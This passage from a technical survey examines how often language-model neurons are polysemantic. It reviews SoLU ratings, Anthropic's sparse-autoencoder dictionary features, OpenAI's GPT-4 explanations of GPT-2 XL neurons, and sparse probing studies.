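Describing the same model with the activation function $z \odot e^{z}$ would not change its output, but it could change the neurons' top examples. Suppose one text gives the four neurons inputs of $(4, 1, 4, 1)$ and another gives $(3, 0, 0, 0)$. Under SoLU, the first neuron has an activation of about 1.9 on the first text and 2.6 on the second. Under $z \odot e^{z}$, the values are about 218 and 60, which reverses the ranking. SoLU ranks texts higher when few other neurons are active, and those texts may well be the easiest to explain.

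Elhage and colleagues suspected that features spread over several neurons remained as small activations, which LayerNorm then enlarged. To check this, they collected examples at many activation levels and compared the values before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, they had a strong impression that more examples failed to fit the neuron's apparent meaning after LayerNorm, especially at low activations.

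One of the researchers also examined a single neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was not blinded, and the paper warns that this informal test could be biased, though it describes the effect as striking. A single neuron can't show how common polysemantic neurons are, but the result is what one would expect if LayerNorm restored features that SoLU had hidden. Elhage and colleagues also treat the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

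When the raters discussed their ratings afterwards, the strict rater seemed less willing than the others to ignore small activations. This lowered the rater's score for standard neurons but not for SoLU neurons, perhaps because SoLU had already made the small activations barely visible. If so, the larger gap this rater found doesn't necessarily mean that SoLU neurons are cleaner, since LayerNorm can make the same activations large again.

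Some evidence suggests that SoLU models differ from standard ones in ways that overall performance doesn't reveal. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Brown, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained linear map. Predictions were worse when SoLU layers fed into GELU layers than when GELU layers fed into SoLU layers. The researchers conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. If so, SoLU neurons might look simpler partly because the model represents less. But the models had only three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters, and the researchers caution that the result may not hold for much larger ones.

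### Later doubts about the ratings

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that neurons that look monosemantic when they fire strongly would usually be monosemantic at weaker activations too, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations. They now consider the measure a poor guide for building monosemantic models.

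In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a later Anthropic paper, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe the earlier study's reliance on top examples as a weakness. They report that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by the examples that activate them most strongly, so they rate neurons across their whole activation range. They also gave up on removing polysemanticity through the architecture, after finding that individual neurons still responded to several features even in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time.

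*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU transformers uncommon, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the LayerNorm problem as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by training it with few nonzero weights, instead of changing one activation function. The 35% figure from the standard transformers is therefore the relevant one for estimating how common polysemantic neurons are in ordinary models, although the study did not include the gated layers that many newer models use.

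The later doubts apply less directly to the 35% for standard models than to the 60% for SoLU, because nothing in the standard models made strong activations look clean while weak ones stayed mixed. But some of the neurons behind the 35% may respond to unrelated things when they fire weakly, and some of the remaining 65% may follow a rule that the raters missed in their two minutes. The true share of monosemantic neurons could be higher or lower than 35%, depending on which error is more common.

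## Ratings across the whole activation range in a one-layer model

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published ratings that covered each neuron's whole activation range. At least half of the neurons got the lowest possible score.

The model was very small, with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. It was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes web pages, scientific papers and computer code.

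Neurons were not the main subject of the study. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the vector $h$ of 512 activations as a sum of a few directions out of 4,096:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{4096} f_j v_j.$$

Each $v_j$ is a fixed direction, $b$ is a fixed vector, and $f_j \geq 0$ measures how much of direction $j$ is present. A penalty during training keeps most of the $f_j$ at zero. Bricken and colleagues call these 4,096 units features, but we call them dictionary features to avoid confusion with properties of the input. A rater can examine $f_j$ in the same way as a neuron's activation, so we can check whether the rater ever gives high marks.

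### The rubric and the scores

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, did the scoring without knowing which units were neurons. The researchers divided each unit's activation range into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled uniformly from them, so a level that the unit rarely reached counted as much as a common one. Jermyn formed a single interpretation from all the levels together, then scored individual intervals against it:

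| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the output tokens that the unit promotes fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether any promoted tokens that don't fit are clearly weaker than those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because the fourth row gives a point only if the third is imperfect. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and dictionary features, or about 2.5 intervals per unit. (A popular account, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, mistakes the 412 intervals for the number of units.)

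The median neuron scored 0, while the median interval of a dictionary feature scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Since no score can be negative, at least half of the rated neurons must have scored 0, but the median doesn't show how well the others did. If about half of the 162 units were neurons, the sampling error on a share of 50% would be roughly 10 percentage points in each direction.

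Features did not score well just because they came from a dictionary. The researchers trained another autoencoder on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. Its features fell into two groups, one scoring 0 and the other scoring above 0 but below the real model's features.

A score of 0 means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis, since every row of the rubric depends on having one. A neuron with that score isn't necessarily polysemantic, and the same is true of neurons labeled "not interpretable" in the SoLU study. A polysemantic neuron could also score well above 0. For example, if a rater noticed that a neuron fires on both citations and Korean, the tokens would fit that description, and the neuron might lose points only for specificity.

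### Scores from a language model

Bricken and colleagues also had Claude 2, a much larger language model, explain each unit from 49 examples that covered all activation levels and included some random text. In a separate session, Claude used the explanation to predict the unit's activation on each token of 60 new nine-token excerpts. The explanation score is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the predicted and real activations. Dictionary features scored significantly higher than neurons, which agrees with Jermyn's ratings.

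Another test checked whether explanations predicted a neuron's or dictionary feature's effect on the output. Claude read the explanation and judged whether each of 100 tokens would plausibly come next. Half were tokens that the neuron or feature promotes and half were random, so guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy was 74% for dictionary features and 58% for neurons. The median neuron reached only 53%, so a minority of neurons with much higher scores must have raised the average.

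A high explanation score doesn't show that a unit reflects anything the model has learned. Dictionary features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the real model, because many of them fired on a single token such as "span", which is trivial to explain. The rest scored about as well as the real model's neurons. Low scores for neurons are still what one would expect if they follow no simple rule.

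The size of the gap also depends on the choice of excerpts. Half of them came from across the unit's activation range, so the unit fired in far more of them than it would in random text. When the researchers reweighted the excerpts to correct for this, the scores of many dictionary features fell close to 0, while neurons' scores changed less. A typical dictionary feature fires on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so even a few false positives greatly lower its score on ordinary text.

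### Citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean

The paper's main example of a polysemantic neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. It is hard to think of a property these four share that would make them all part of one feature.

The neuron's top examples would reveal the mixture only if several of the four kinds of text reach its highest activations. A histogram of the neuron's activations, coloured by kind of text, can show whether they do.

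Both arrangements occur in other models. Haider and colleagues show one polysemantic hidden-state coordinate in GPT-2 whose concepts occupy partly separate activation ranges, and another whose concepts overlap completely. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to snow at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones. Methods that explain only the highest activations miss the neuron's response to dogs.

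In the one-layer model, one dictionary feature responds to Arabic script, and its direction $v_j$ has entries of at least 0.1 in size for 27 neurons. Yet when Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of every neuron, they found only one Arabic excerpt, from a neuron whose other top examples were 18 English texts and one in Cyrillic script. Someone who relied on top examples would conclude that hardly any neuron in the layer responds to Arabic.

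The neuron whose activations best matched this dictionary feature was number 489. Its histogram consists of text in various non-English languages, with only a small share in Arabic. Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages can share a neuron with little interference because they rarely occur together. But one could also call neuron 489 a monosemantic detector of non-English text, whereas no such single description fits the neuron that responds to Korean, citations and HTTP requests.

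### Why the full range gives a harsher verdict

An interpretation based on top examples has to fit only a neuron's strongest activations. Requiring it to fit every activation level gives the neuron more chances to fail. For image models, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) counts a neuron as non-polysemic only if the labels for all its activation ranges are related, and finds that about 85% of neurons are polysemic. An earlier study by Mu and Andreas found 31% using only the highest activations. Part of the increase may not reflect second meanings, since the labels for some low ranges covered almost the whole dataset and described nothing specific.

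Weak firings are also very common. Bricken and colleagues found that, on randomly drawn text, an average of 54% of a neuron's activations were zero, so the average neuron was active on nearly half of the tokens. No narrow topic covers that much of the Pile, so a neuron that is active this often must respond to something broad, to several things or to a good deal of noise.

Sampling from activation intervals of equal width was less harsh than sampling firings at random would have been. Suppose a neuron fires 10,000 times at levels between 0 and 1 and 50 times at levels between 9 and 10. A random sample of firings would come almost entirely from the 10,000, while a list of top examples would come only from the 50. Intervals of equal width give both levels the same weight.

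The wider range can't easily explain all the zeros, however. Jermyn also saw each neuron's strongest activations, and if those shared a clear pattern, he should have been able to form at least a tentative hypothesis, even if the weaker ones were confusing. Many of the neurons that scored 0 may have had confusing strong activations as well, which would fit the SoLU study, where 65% of standard neurons failed. Bricken and colleagues did not rate the same neurons again from their strongest activations alone, so we don't know how many zeros were due to the weaker ones.

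### Whether weak activations matter

One objection is that weak activations may affect the output too little to matter. In a one-layer model, a neuron's effect on next-token scores is roughly proportional to its activation, so a neuron firing at a tenth of its maximum has about a tenth of its maximum effect. Bricken and colleagues use this argument to defend their dictionary features. Arabic made up only 25% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature was barely active, but 98% of those where its activation exceeded 5. They argue that the large activations matter most and recommend weighting each level of the histogram by its activation.

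Under that weighting, many weak firings can together outweigh a few strong ones. In the example above, the 50 strong firings have a total activation of about 475, while the 10,000 weak ones have a total of about 5,000, roughly ten times as much. For the Arabic feature, most of the total came from Arabic text. Text that fits a neuron's apparent meaning may not account for most of that neuron's total, so each neuron has to be checked separately.

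The Arabic feature is also a reason to take weak activations seriously. Almost no neuron has Arabic text among its strongest activations, yet removing the feature from the layer made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The model must therefore be using changes in activation that top examples don't reveal. The three largest entries in the feature's direction, in magnitude, were negative, which means that Arabic text lowers those neurons' activations. Looking only at strong activations would miss most of how this layer represents Arabic.

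However, requiring a single interpretation to fit at every activation level would disqualify many dictionary features too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a feature Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge, from a later and much larger model, is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Bricken and colleagues also found that their interpretations fitted lower activation intervals less well, and they concede that some polysemanticity may be hidden there. But their dictionary features still had a median score of 12 under the rule that gave neurons a median of 0, so a somewhat worse fit at weak activations is not enough to produce a score of 0.

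### A single rater and a single layer

Jermyn was an author of the paper and had helped to write the rubric. He rated the units blind, but as an experienced rater he might still have guessed which were neurons, since neurons fire on far more text than dictionary features do. He was also the only rater, so agreement between raters can't be measured, and the SoLU raters had differed by 20 percentage points on standard neurons. Claude's scores partly address these concerns. Bricken and colleagues also put all the units online and invited readers to sort them at random and judge for themselves.

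The model's small size is a more serious limitation. Anthropic writes in its summary of the paper that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior", but the ratings behind this claim come from one layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model because it takes little compute to train and its effects on the output are easy to calculate. They acknowledge that the results may be less likely to carry over to deeper models, but reply that other researchers have found interpretable dictionary features in such models. Cunningham, for example, found dictionary features substantially easier to explain than neurons in one MLP layer of a six-layer model. This supports ranking dictionary features above neurons, but it doesn't show that the typical neuron in a large model would also score 0.

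The model's small size could bias the result in either direction. Bricken and colleagues expect a small model to represent fewer features than a large one, so fewer should have to share each neuron. But this model has only 512 neurons, while a single MLP layer of the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied has 4,096. A deep model can also build up a concept over several layers and may give it a dedicated neuron in a late layer, whereas in a one-layer model the same neurons have to recognise the context and adjust the prediction in one step.

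Two further results, both from one-layer models, make it unlikely that this network was a fluke. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy from a different random starting point and looked for the closest match to each neuron. The median correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.72 for dictionary features, so most neurons did not reappear in the same form. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reports a replication on a model with GELU activations. Only 4% of its dictionary features were well explained by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons, so most of what the autoencoder found in that model would be hard to see by reading neurons one at a time.

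## GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In May 2023, OpenAI released a written explanation of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model has 307,200 of these neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. At the two minutes per neuron that the SoLU raters allowed themselves, one person would need about five years of full-time work to examine them all. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, a much larger model, to write and grade the explanations.

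Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher on a scale where 1 is perfect. A low score can come from a poor explanation or a poor grader as well as from polysemanticity, so the other 99.7% may not all be polysemantic.

### How GPT-4 explained and graded a neuron

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the first step. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with the activation next to each one. GPT-4 answered with a short phrase such as "days of the week". (A set of course notes, Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, gives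 slightly different figures: 50,000 excerpts, of which GPT-4 saw the top 20.)

In the second step, GPT-4 simulated the neuron by predicting how strongly it would fire on each token of some new excerpts, given only the explanation. The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activations. In a successful example from *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 explained neuron 131 in layer 5 as responding to citations, and the predicted and real activations were both high on citations in a new text.

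The simulator's predictions have to be right token by token. Suppose a neuron fires on whatever word follows "pizza", and the explanation is "mentions of pizza". A person would call the explanation nearly correct, but a simulator that predicts activity on "pizza" itself would get a correlation of about zero.

GPT-4 wrote each explanation using only the examples that activated the neuron most strongly. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data, Bills and colleagues found that this method gave the best scores and that adding examples with weaker activations lowered them. The explanations therefore describe only the top of each neuron's activation range.

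OpenAI also mistakenly ran the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of GELU from the original, according to its August 2023 notice, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces in a description of the code. In GPT-2 small, this changed a typical activation by about 0.01, and one in a thousand by more than 0.17. OpenAI said the model's behaviour stayed very similar. Errors of this size matter little for strong activations, but they could distort weak ones.

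### Scoring on random text, on top examples and by ablation

The score depends on which excerpts the simulator has to predict. Random excerpts show how well an explanation fits the neuron's ordinary behaviour, but most neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have a 97% chance of containing no firing, and the correlation can't be computed when the real activations don't vary.

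Bills and colleagues therefore also used top-and-random scoring. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the sample as five excerpts containing top activations and five random excerpts. The top excerpts guarantee that the neuron fires, and the random ones lower the score of an explanation that predicts activity everywhere.

This choice makes the score less sensitive to polysemanticity. Atkinson and Feucht explain that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and that top-and-random scores let researchers test the method as if that problem were already solved. The five top excerpts may all contain the feature that activates the neuron most strongly, and any other feature can lower the score only if it appears in the five random excerpts. A high score on random text alone is better evidence that a neuron responds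 to only one feature, and OpenAI published a list of neurons with such scores under the heading "possibly monosemantic?".

Ablation scoring measures an explanation by its consequences. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, lets the rest of the model run as usual and checks how much the next-token probabilities change. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht, the score is

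$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x)),\; m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu),\; m(x)\big)\right]}.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's predictions on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the tokens of the text. The score is 1 if substituting the simulated activations leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0 if it changes them as much as fixing the neuron at its average does.

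Ablation scoring would help show whether weak activations matter, since an error that has no effect on the model's output doesn't lower the score. But it takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation scoring after finding that it was a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

### The results

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that the explanations scored 0.15 on average. OpenAI says only that "over 1,000" neurons had explanations scoring 0.8 or higher, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) converts to 0.33% of neurons. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 such neurons in the released data, or 0.6%.

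OpenAI says that most of these well-explained neurons "are not very interesting". Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are mainly in early layers. Many neurons there may respond to particular words, a behavior that is easy to describe and simulate. To find neurons that depend on context, Bills and colleagues compared their explanations with a lookup table of each neuron's average activation on each token. One of the neurons they found this way responds to similes.

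Scores fell in later layers. They also fell sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models, possibly because those models have more layers that are hard to explain. The lower scores are not enough to conclude that neurons in larger models are more polysemantic. The features may just be harder to recognise, as Elhage and colleagues suggested for their own largest models, and the explainer and simulator did not improve as the models under study grew.

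Scores rose only slowly as explainers improved. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, but theirs also scored poorly, so GPT-4's weaker explanations can't fully account for the low scores. GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating neurons, so even a careful person's explanation could score low because GPT-4 applied it badly.

Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its explanation and revised the explanation using the neuron's activations on them. This revision doesn't change the neuron, so part of the original shortfall was due to the explanations. Bills and colleagues got higher scores, too, when they trained models with different activation functions, much as people had given the SoLU models better ratings.

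In another experiment, Bills and colleagues looked for units that are easier to explain than neurons. They started with a random direction in a layer's activations, had GPT-4 explain it and had the simulator predict its activations. They held those predictions fixed, adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with them, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. About 1.5% of neurons scored higher than the average optimised direction.

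So GPT-4 can explain and simulate some units in that layer well, and the grader does not give low scores to everything. But the procedure favours directions that GPT-4 can describe easily, and the comparison is between directions selected for high scores and unselected neurons.

### How many triggers would explain a low score?

OpenAI says that a neuron with no short explanation could represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Jeff Wu, one of the project's leaders, favoured the first possibility for many neurons. He said in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* that they "activate on five or six different things" without any visible pattern.

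We can work out what score such a neuron should get. Suppose a neuron has $K$ triggers that never overlap. Each makes up a share $q$ of the tokens, and the neuron's activation is 1 on every trigger and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that the explanation describes one trigger perfectly and omits the others, and that the simulator makes no mistakes, so the predicted activation is 1 on that trigger and 0 elsewhere. The variance of the real activations is $Kq(1-Kq)$, the variance of the predictions is $q(1-q)$, and their covariance is $q - Kq^2$. The correlation is therefore

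$$r = \frac{q(1-Kq)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)\,Kq(1-Kq)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-Kq}{K(1-q)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where the last step assumes that the neuron fires rarely. Two triggers give a score of 0.71, five give 0.45 and six give 0.41. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, which would require about 46 triggers.

Forty-six equally important triggers per neuron is much more than anyone has reported. The small sample of excerpts explains part of the gap. Suppose each of the five top excerpts contains one firing, caused by a trigger drawn at random. The trigger in the explanation may be missing from all five, and the score is then about zero. Over many such draws, a neuron with five triggers scores 0.36 on average instead of 0.45, and 14 triggers are enough to lower the average to 0.147. Fourteen is still more than twice as many as Wu described.

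Poor explanations could account for the rest. The calculation above assumed an explanation that was too narrow for the neuron. Suppose instead that the neuron has one trigger, such as the number "2000", and the explanation covers $M$ equally common things, such as all recent years. The roles of the two variances are then reversed, and the correlation is $1/\sqrt{M}$. A monosemantic neuron with an explanation 46 times too broad gets the same score as a neuron with 46 triggers and an explanation that captures only one of them. If both problems occur, the correlation is about $1/\sqrt{KM}$. For a neuron with five triggers and an explanation nine times too broad, it is about 0.15.

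The explanations were often too broad, as both *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* and the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues mention. How much this lowered the scores depends on the concept. If GPT-4 writes "verbs" for a neuron that responds to one verb, every excerpt contains several false predictions. If it writes "years" for a neuron that responds to "2000", ten short excerpts may contain no other year, so the mistake does not lower the score. EleutherAI, a research group that has built its own tools for explaining neurons, also criticizes random excerpts as a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad.

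The average also hides differences between neurons. If a third of the neurons in a layer scored 0.45 and GPT-4's explanations failed completely for the other two thirds, the average would again be 0.15. In that case, we couldn't tell how many triggers most of the layer's neurons have, even if we understood the scoring method perfectly.

Neurons with high scores can also be polysemantic. The squared correlation is roughly the explained trigger's share of the neuron's total squared activation on the scored text, which depends on how common each trigger is and how strongly it activates the neuron. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a share of 64%, so more than a third of the squared activation could come from triggers the explanation does not mention. For example, a neuron that fires at 10 on legal terms and at 3 on nine other equally common things would score 0.74 on a long random text, but could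 score close to 1 with top-and-random scoring.

### Testing the best explanations

Huang and colleagues checked the highest-scoring explanations for two kinds of error. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8.

To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a neuron's explanation and put each one in a sentence. If the explanation is right, the neuron should fire on all 20 words or phrases. To find omissions, they searched a large collection of text for words that the neuron fires on, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each word fits the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid.

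The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their explanations (the precision), but only 50% of the words on which they fired fit the explanations (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, and it was zero when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations are therefore informative, but they are wrong about half the time even for the neurons that GPT-4 seemed to explain best. Precision was higher for explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling (78%), than for the rest (62%).

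Among these 300 neurons, explanations with higher explanation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues give an invented example of how an explanation can earn a perfect score and still be half wrong. A neuron fires only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the simulator is not tested on "2001", so the error doesn't lower the score.

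The omissions are the most relevant errors to polysemanticity, since they show what else a neuron responds to. Huang and colleagues read 100 explanations with errors of this kind and found at least six where the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the explanation said. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to small or minor changes, but its activations were about as high for big or major ones. That neuron may well be monosemantic and respond to a single feature, the size of a change.

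Another neuron, with the explanation "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and it tended not to fire on days that didn't follow "on". This suggests that the neuron responds to a single pattern with several facets, though it could look like a mixture of calendar terms and internet companies to a reader who doesn't see the preceding word.

In most cases, however, the neuron fired on inputs that were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own. This is expected of a polysemantic neuron, and it occurred among the best-explained 0.6% of neurons in the model. Huang and colleagues do not report how many neurons it affected, and a minority of neurons could account for most of the errors. They also counted any activation above zero as firing, so a weak response to an unrelated word affects recall as much as a strong one, although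 GPT-4's explanations were meant to cover only the strong responses.

Some errors can't be classified because the explanation is too vague. More than 30% of the explanations in the dataset contain the phrase "related to", and many name a general concept and then a special case, such as "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". If that neuron fires on "Paris", readers will disagree about whether the explanation covers it or the neuron has a second feature.

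Huang and colleagues also tried to predict a concept from several neurons at once, by training a linear classifier on the neurons with the most similar explanations. With 16 neurons the F1 score rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. This might mean information about the concept is spread across the whole layer. The evidence is weak, though, because a classifier that labels every example positive would score 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

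### Whether the explained neurons affect the output

A neuron can respond to a concept without the model using that response. Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses neurons' responses by copying activations from one prompt to another. The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a set of neurons encodes the year, copying their activations from that prompt into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

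They designed similar tasks for numbers, verbs, places, people's names, expressions of time and plurals, which together cover about 80,000 of the explanations, or 27%. For each task, they chose neurons in three ways: at random, by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to the concept, and by how well their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones. They had more effect on the numbers task, but still much less than neurons chosen by their activations.

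The model has neurons that are useful for these tasks, but GPT-4's explanations mostly failed to identify them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

This result is weak evidence about how many neurons are polysemantic. If 100 monosemantic neurons all encoded the year, changing one of them would do almost nothing, because the other 99 would still encode the original year. The transplants do show that even a high explanation score does not indicate a neuron's role in the model.

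### Different prompts for the same neurons

OpenAI's prompt listed every token with a number after it, which takes about four times as many tokens as the original text and is difficult to read. Lee and colleagues suspected that this format made GPT-4's task harder than necessary. Of the four alternatives they tried, the most successful showed the excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron fired most strongly.

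With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this prompt raised the average score of 960 randomly drawn neurons by 30%, from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it made no significant difference (0.121 and 0.124 on 480 neurons). An awkward prompt can therefore explain some of a weaker explainer's low scores, but not GPT-4's. Later explainers have reached higher scores on newer models.

GPT-4's explanation of a neuron could change completely with the prompt. The project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* lists its explanations of neuron 674 in layer 42. With one prompt, GPT-4 said the neuron responded to phrases about successful achievement, with another to conversational idioms, and with a third to verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions. For a neuron in layer 5, by contrast, four of the five prompts led GPT-4 to the letters "amy", and the fifth produced "adjectives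 related to texture".

Scores also changed with the simulator. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 for that step, so they used a version of GPT-3.5. In one experiment, they selected neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data and had GPT-4 explain them again with OpenAI's prompt. The same neurons now scored 0.23 on average. Some of the drop is expected, since a few of the neurons will have scored high by luck the first time, and some is probably due to the weaker simulator.

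People judged explanations of such neurons much more favourably. Five of the researchers rated explanations for one neuron per layer from the same group, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. GPT-4's explanations averaged between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5, depending on the prompt. The researchers based their ratings on each neuron's activations in OpenAI's online viewer, where an explanation that matches the highlighted words looks convincing. The simulator, by contrast, had to predict activations on unseen text from the explanation alone.

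## Searching for neurons that match known concepts

In the studies so far, researchers started from a neuron and tried to work out what it means. They can also start from a concept, such as French text, and look for a neuron that matches it, or compute a statistic for every neuron and examine the unusual ones. Such searches have found some of the cleanest neurons known in language models, but they can't show how common clean neurons are, because they skip every neuron that doesn't match something on the researcher's list.

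### Classifiers that use only a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. An ordinary probe uses a whole layer, so its success doesn't reveal which neurons carry the information. In the haystack paper, Gurnee and colleagues allowed each probe only $k$ neurons. For a set $S$ of at most $k$ neurons, the probe predicts that the feature is present if

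$$c + \sum_{i \in S} w_i h_i > 0.$$

There are too many possible sets of $k$ neurons to try them all. The simplest shortcut is to compare each neuron's average activation with and without the feature, keep the $k$ neurons with the largest differences, and fit the weights $w_i$ and the constant $c$. With $k=1$, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation.

Gurnee and colleagues built labelled datasets for more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages, compound words and the occupations of famous people. They tested seven models of different sizes from the Pythia family and used the best layer for each feature in each model. On text not used to train the probes, the best single neuron had an average F1 score of 0.83, against 0.57 for a random neuron. Using eight neurons raised the score only to 0.89. But some features needed far more neurons. A probe needed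 about 1,000 to tell true factual statements from false ones with 90% accuracy.

The 0.83 describes features rather than neurons. One neuron is often enough to detect a given feature, but that neuron may also respond to other things. In the earlier example, every neuron in the layer carries one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. A probe that has to distinguish Python from other programming languages could get a perfect score from one of these neurons, because the probe's dataset contains no romance novels.

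The F1 score also depends on how common the feature is in the dataset. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of the tokens with some feature and on 1% of all other tokens. If a fifth of the examples have the feature, as in several of these datasets, the F1 score is about 0.95. If only one token in a thousand has the feature, as might happen in ordinary text, then in a million tokens the neuron will fire on 950 that have the feature and 9,990 that don't, so more than 90% of its firings are on something else.

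Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron like this. It scored above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, so the neuron may well be monosemantic and the label too narrow. Similarly, the neurons that best identified different kinds of athlete responded to words about each sport in general, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

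### An early neuron that many phrases share

Gurnee and colleagues found the "prime factors" neuron, number 111 in the second layer of the smallest Pythia model, while searching for neurons that distinguish compound words from phrases that share only one of the two words. For each of the 21 compound words they tried, they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly.

The probes could not reveal the many unrelated phrases that also activate compound-word neurons, because every negative example contained one of the compound's two words. All of these neurons had higher recall than precision, as one would expect if they respond to many other things as well as the phrase.

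A model can still use these neurons if it combines several of them. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that fire more on "social security" than on phrases with only one of the two words. Other text activates each neuron more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested. Suppose, for example, that the phrase activates each neuron at 4, and that each neuron has a different trigger that activates it at 7 and leaves the other two at 0. A high activation in any one neuron would not identify the phrase, but the sum would be 12 for "social security" and 7 for each of the other triggers.

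Gurnee and colleagues believe that combining words into phrases in this way is one of the main functions of early layers. As further evidence, they note that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. A simple mathematical model predicts this pattern when many features share a few dimensions, but it describes how features share the residual stream, not how they share neurons. They also acknowledge that something else could explain the weights. The evidence for widespread polysemanticity in early layers therefore consists of examples and an indirect sign, without a count of neurons.

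### A neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues expected properties of a whole passage, such as its language, to be more likely to have their own neurons. They trained probes on passages from the European Parliament in nine languages, using each neuron's average activation over a passage. One neuron seemed to detect French.

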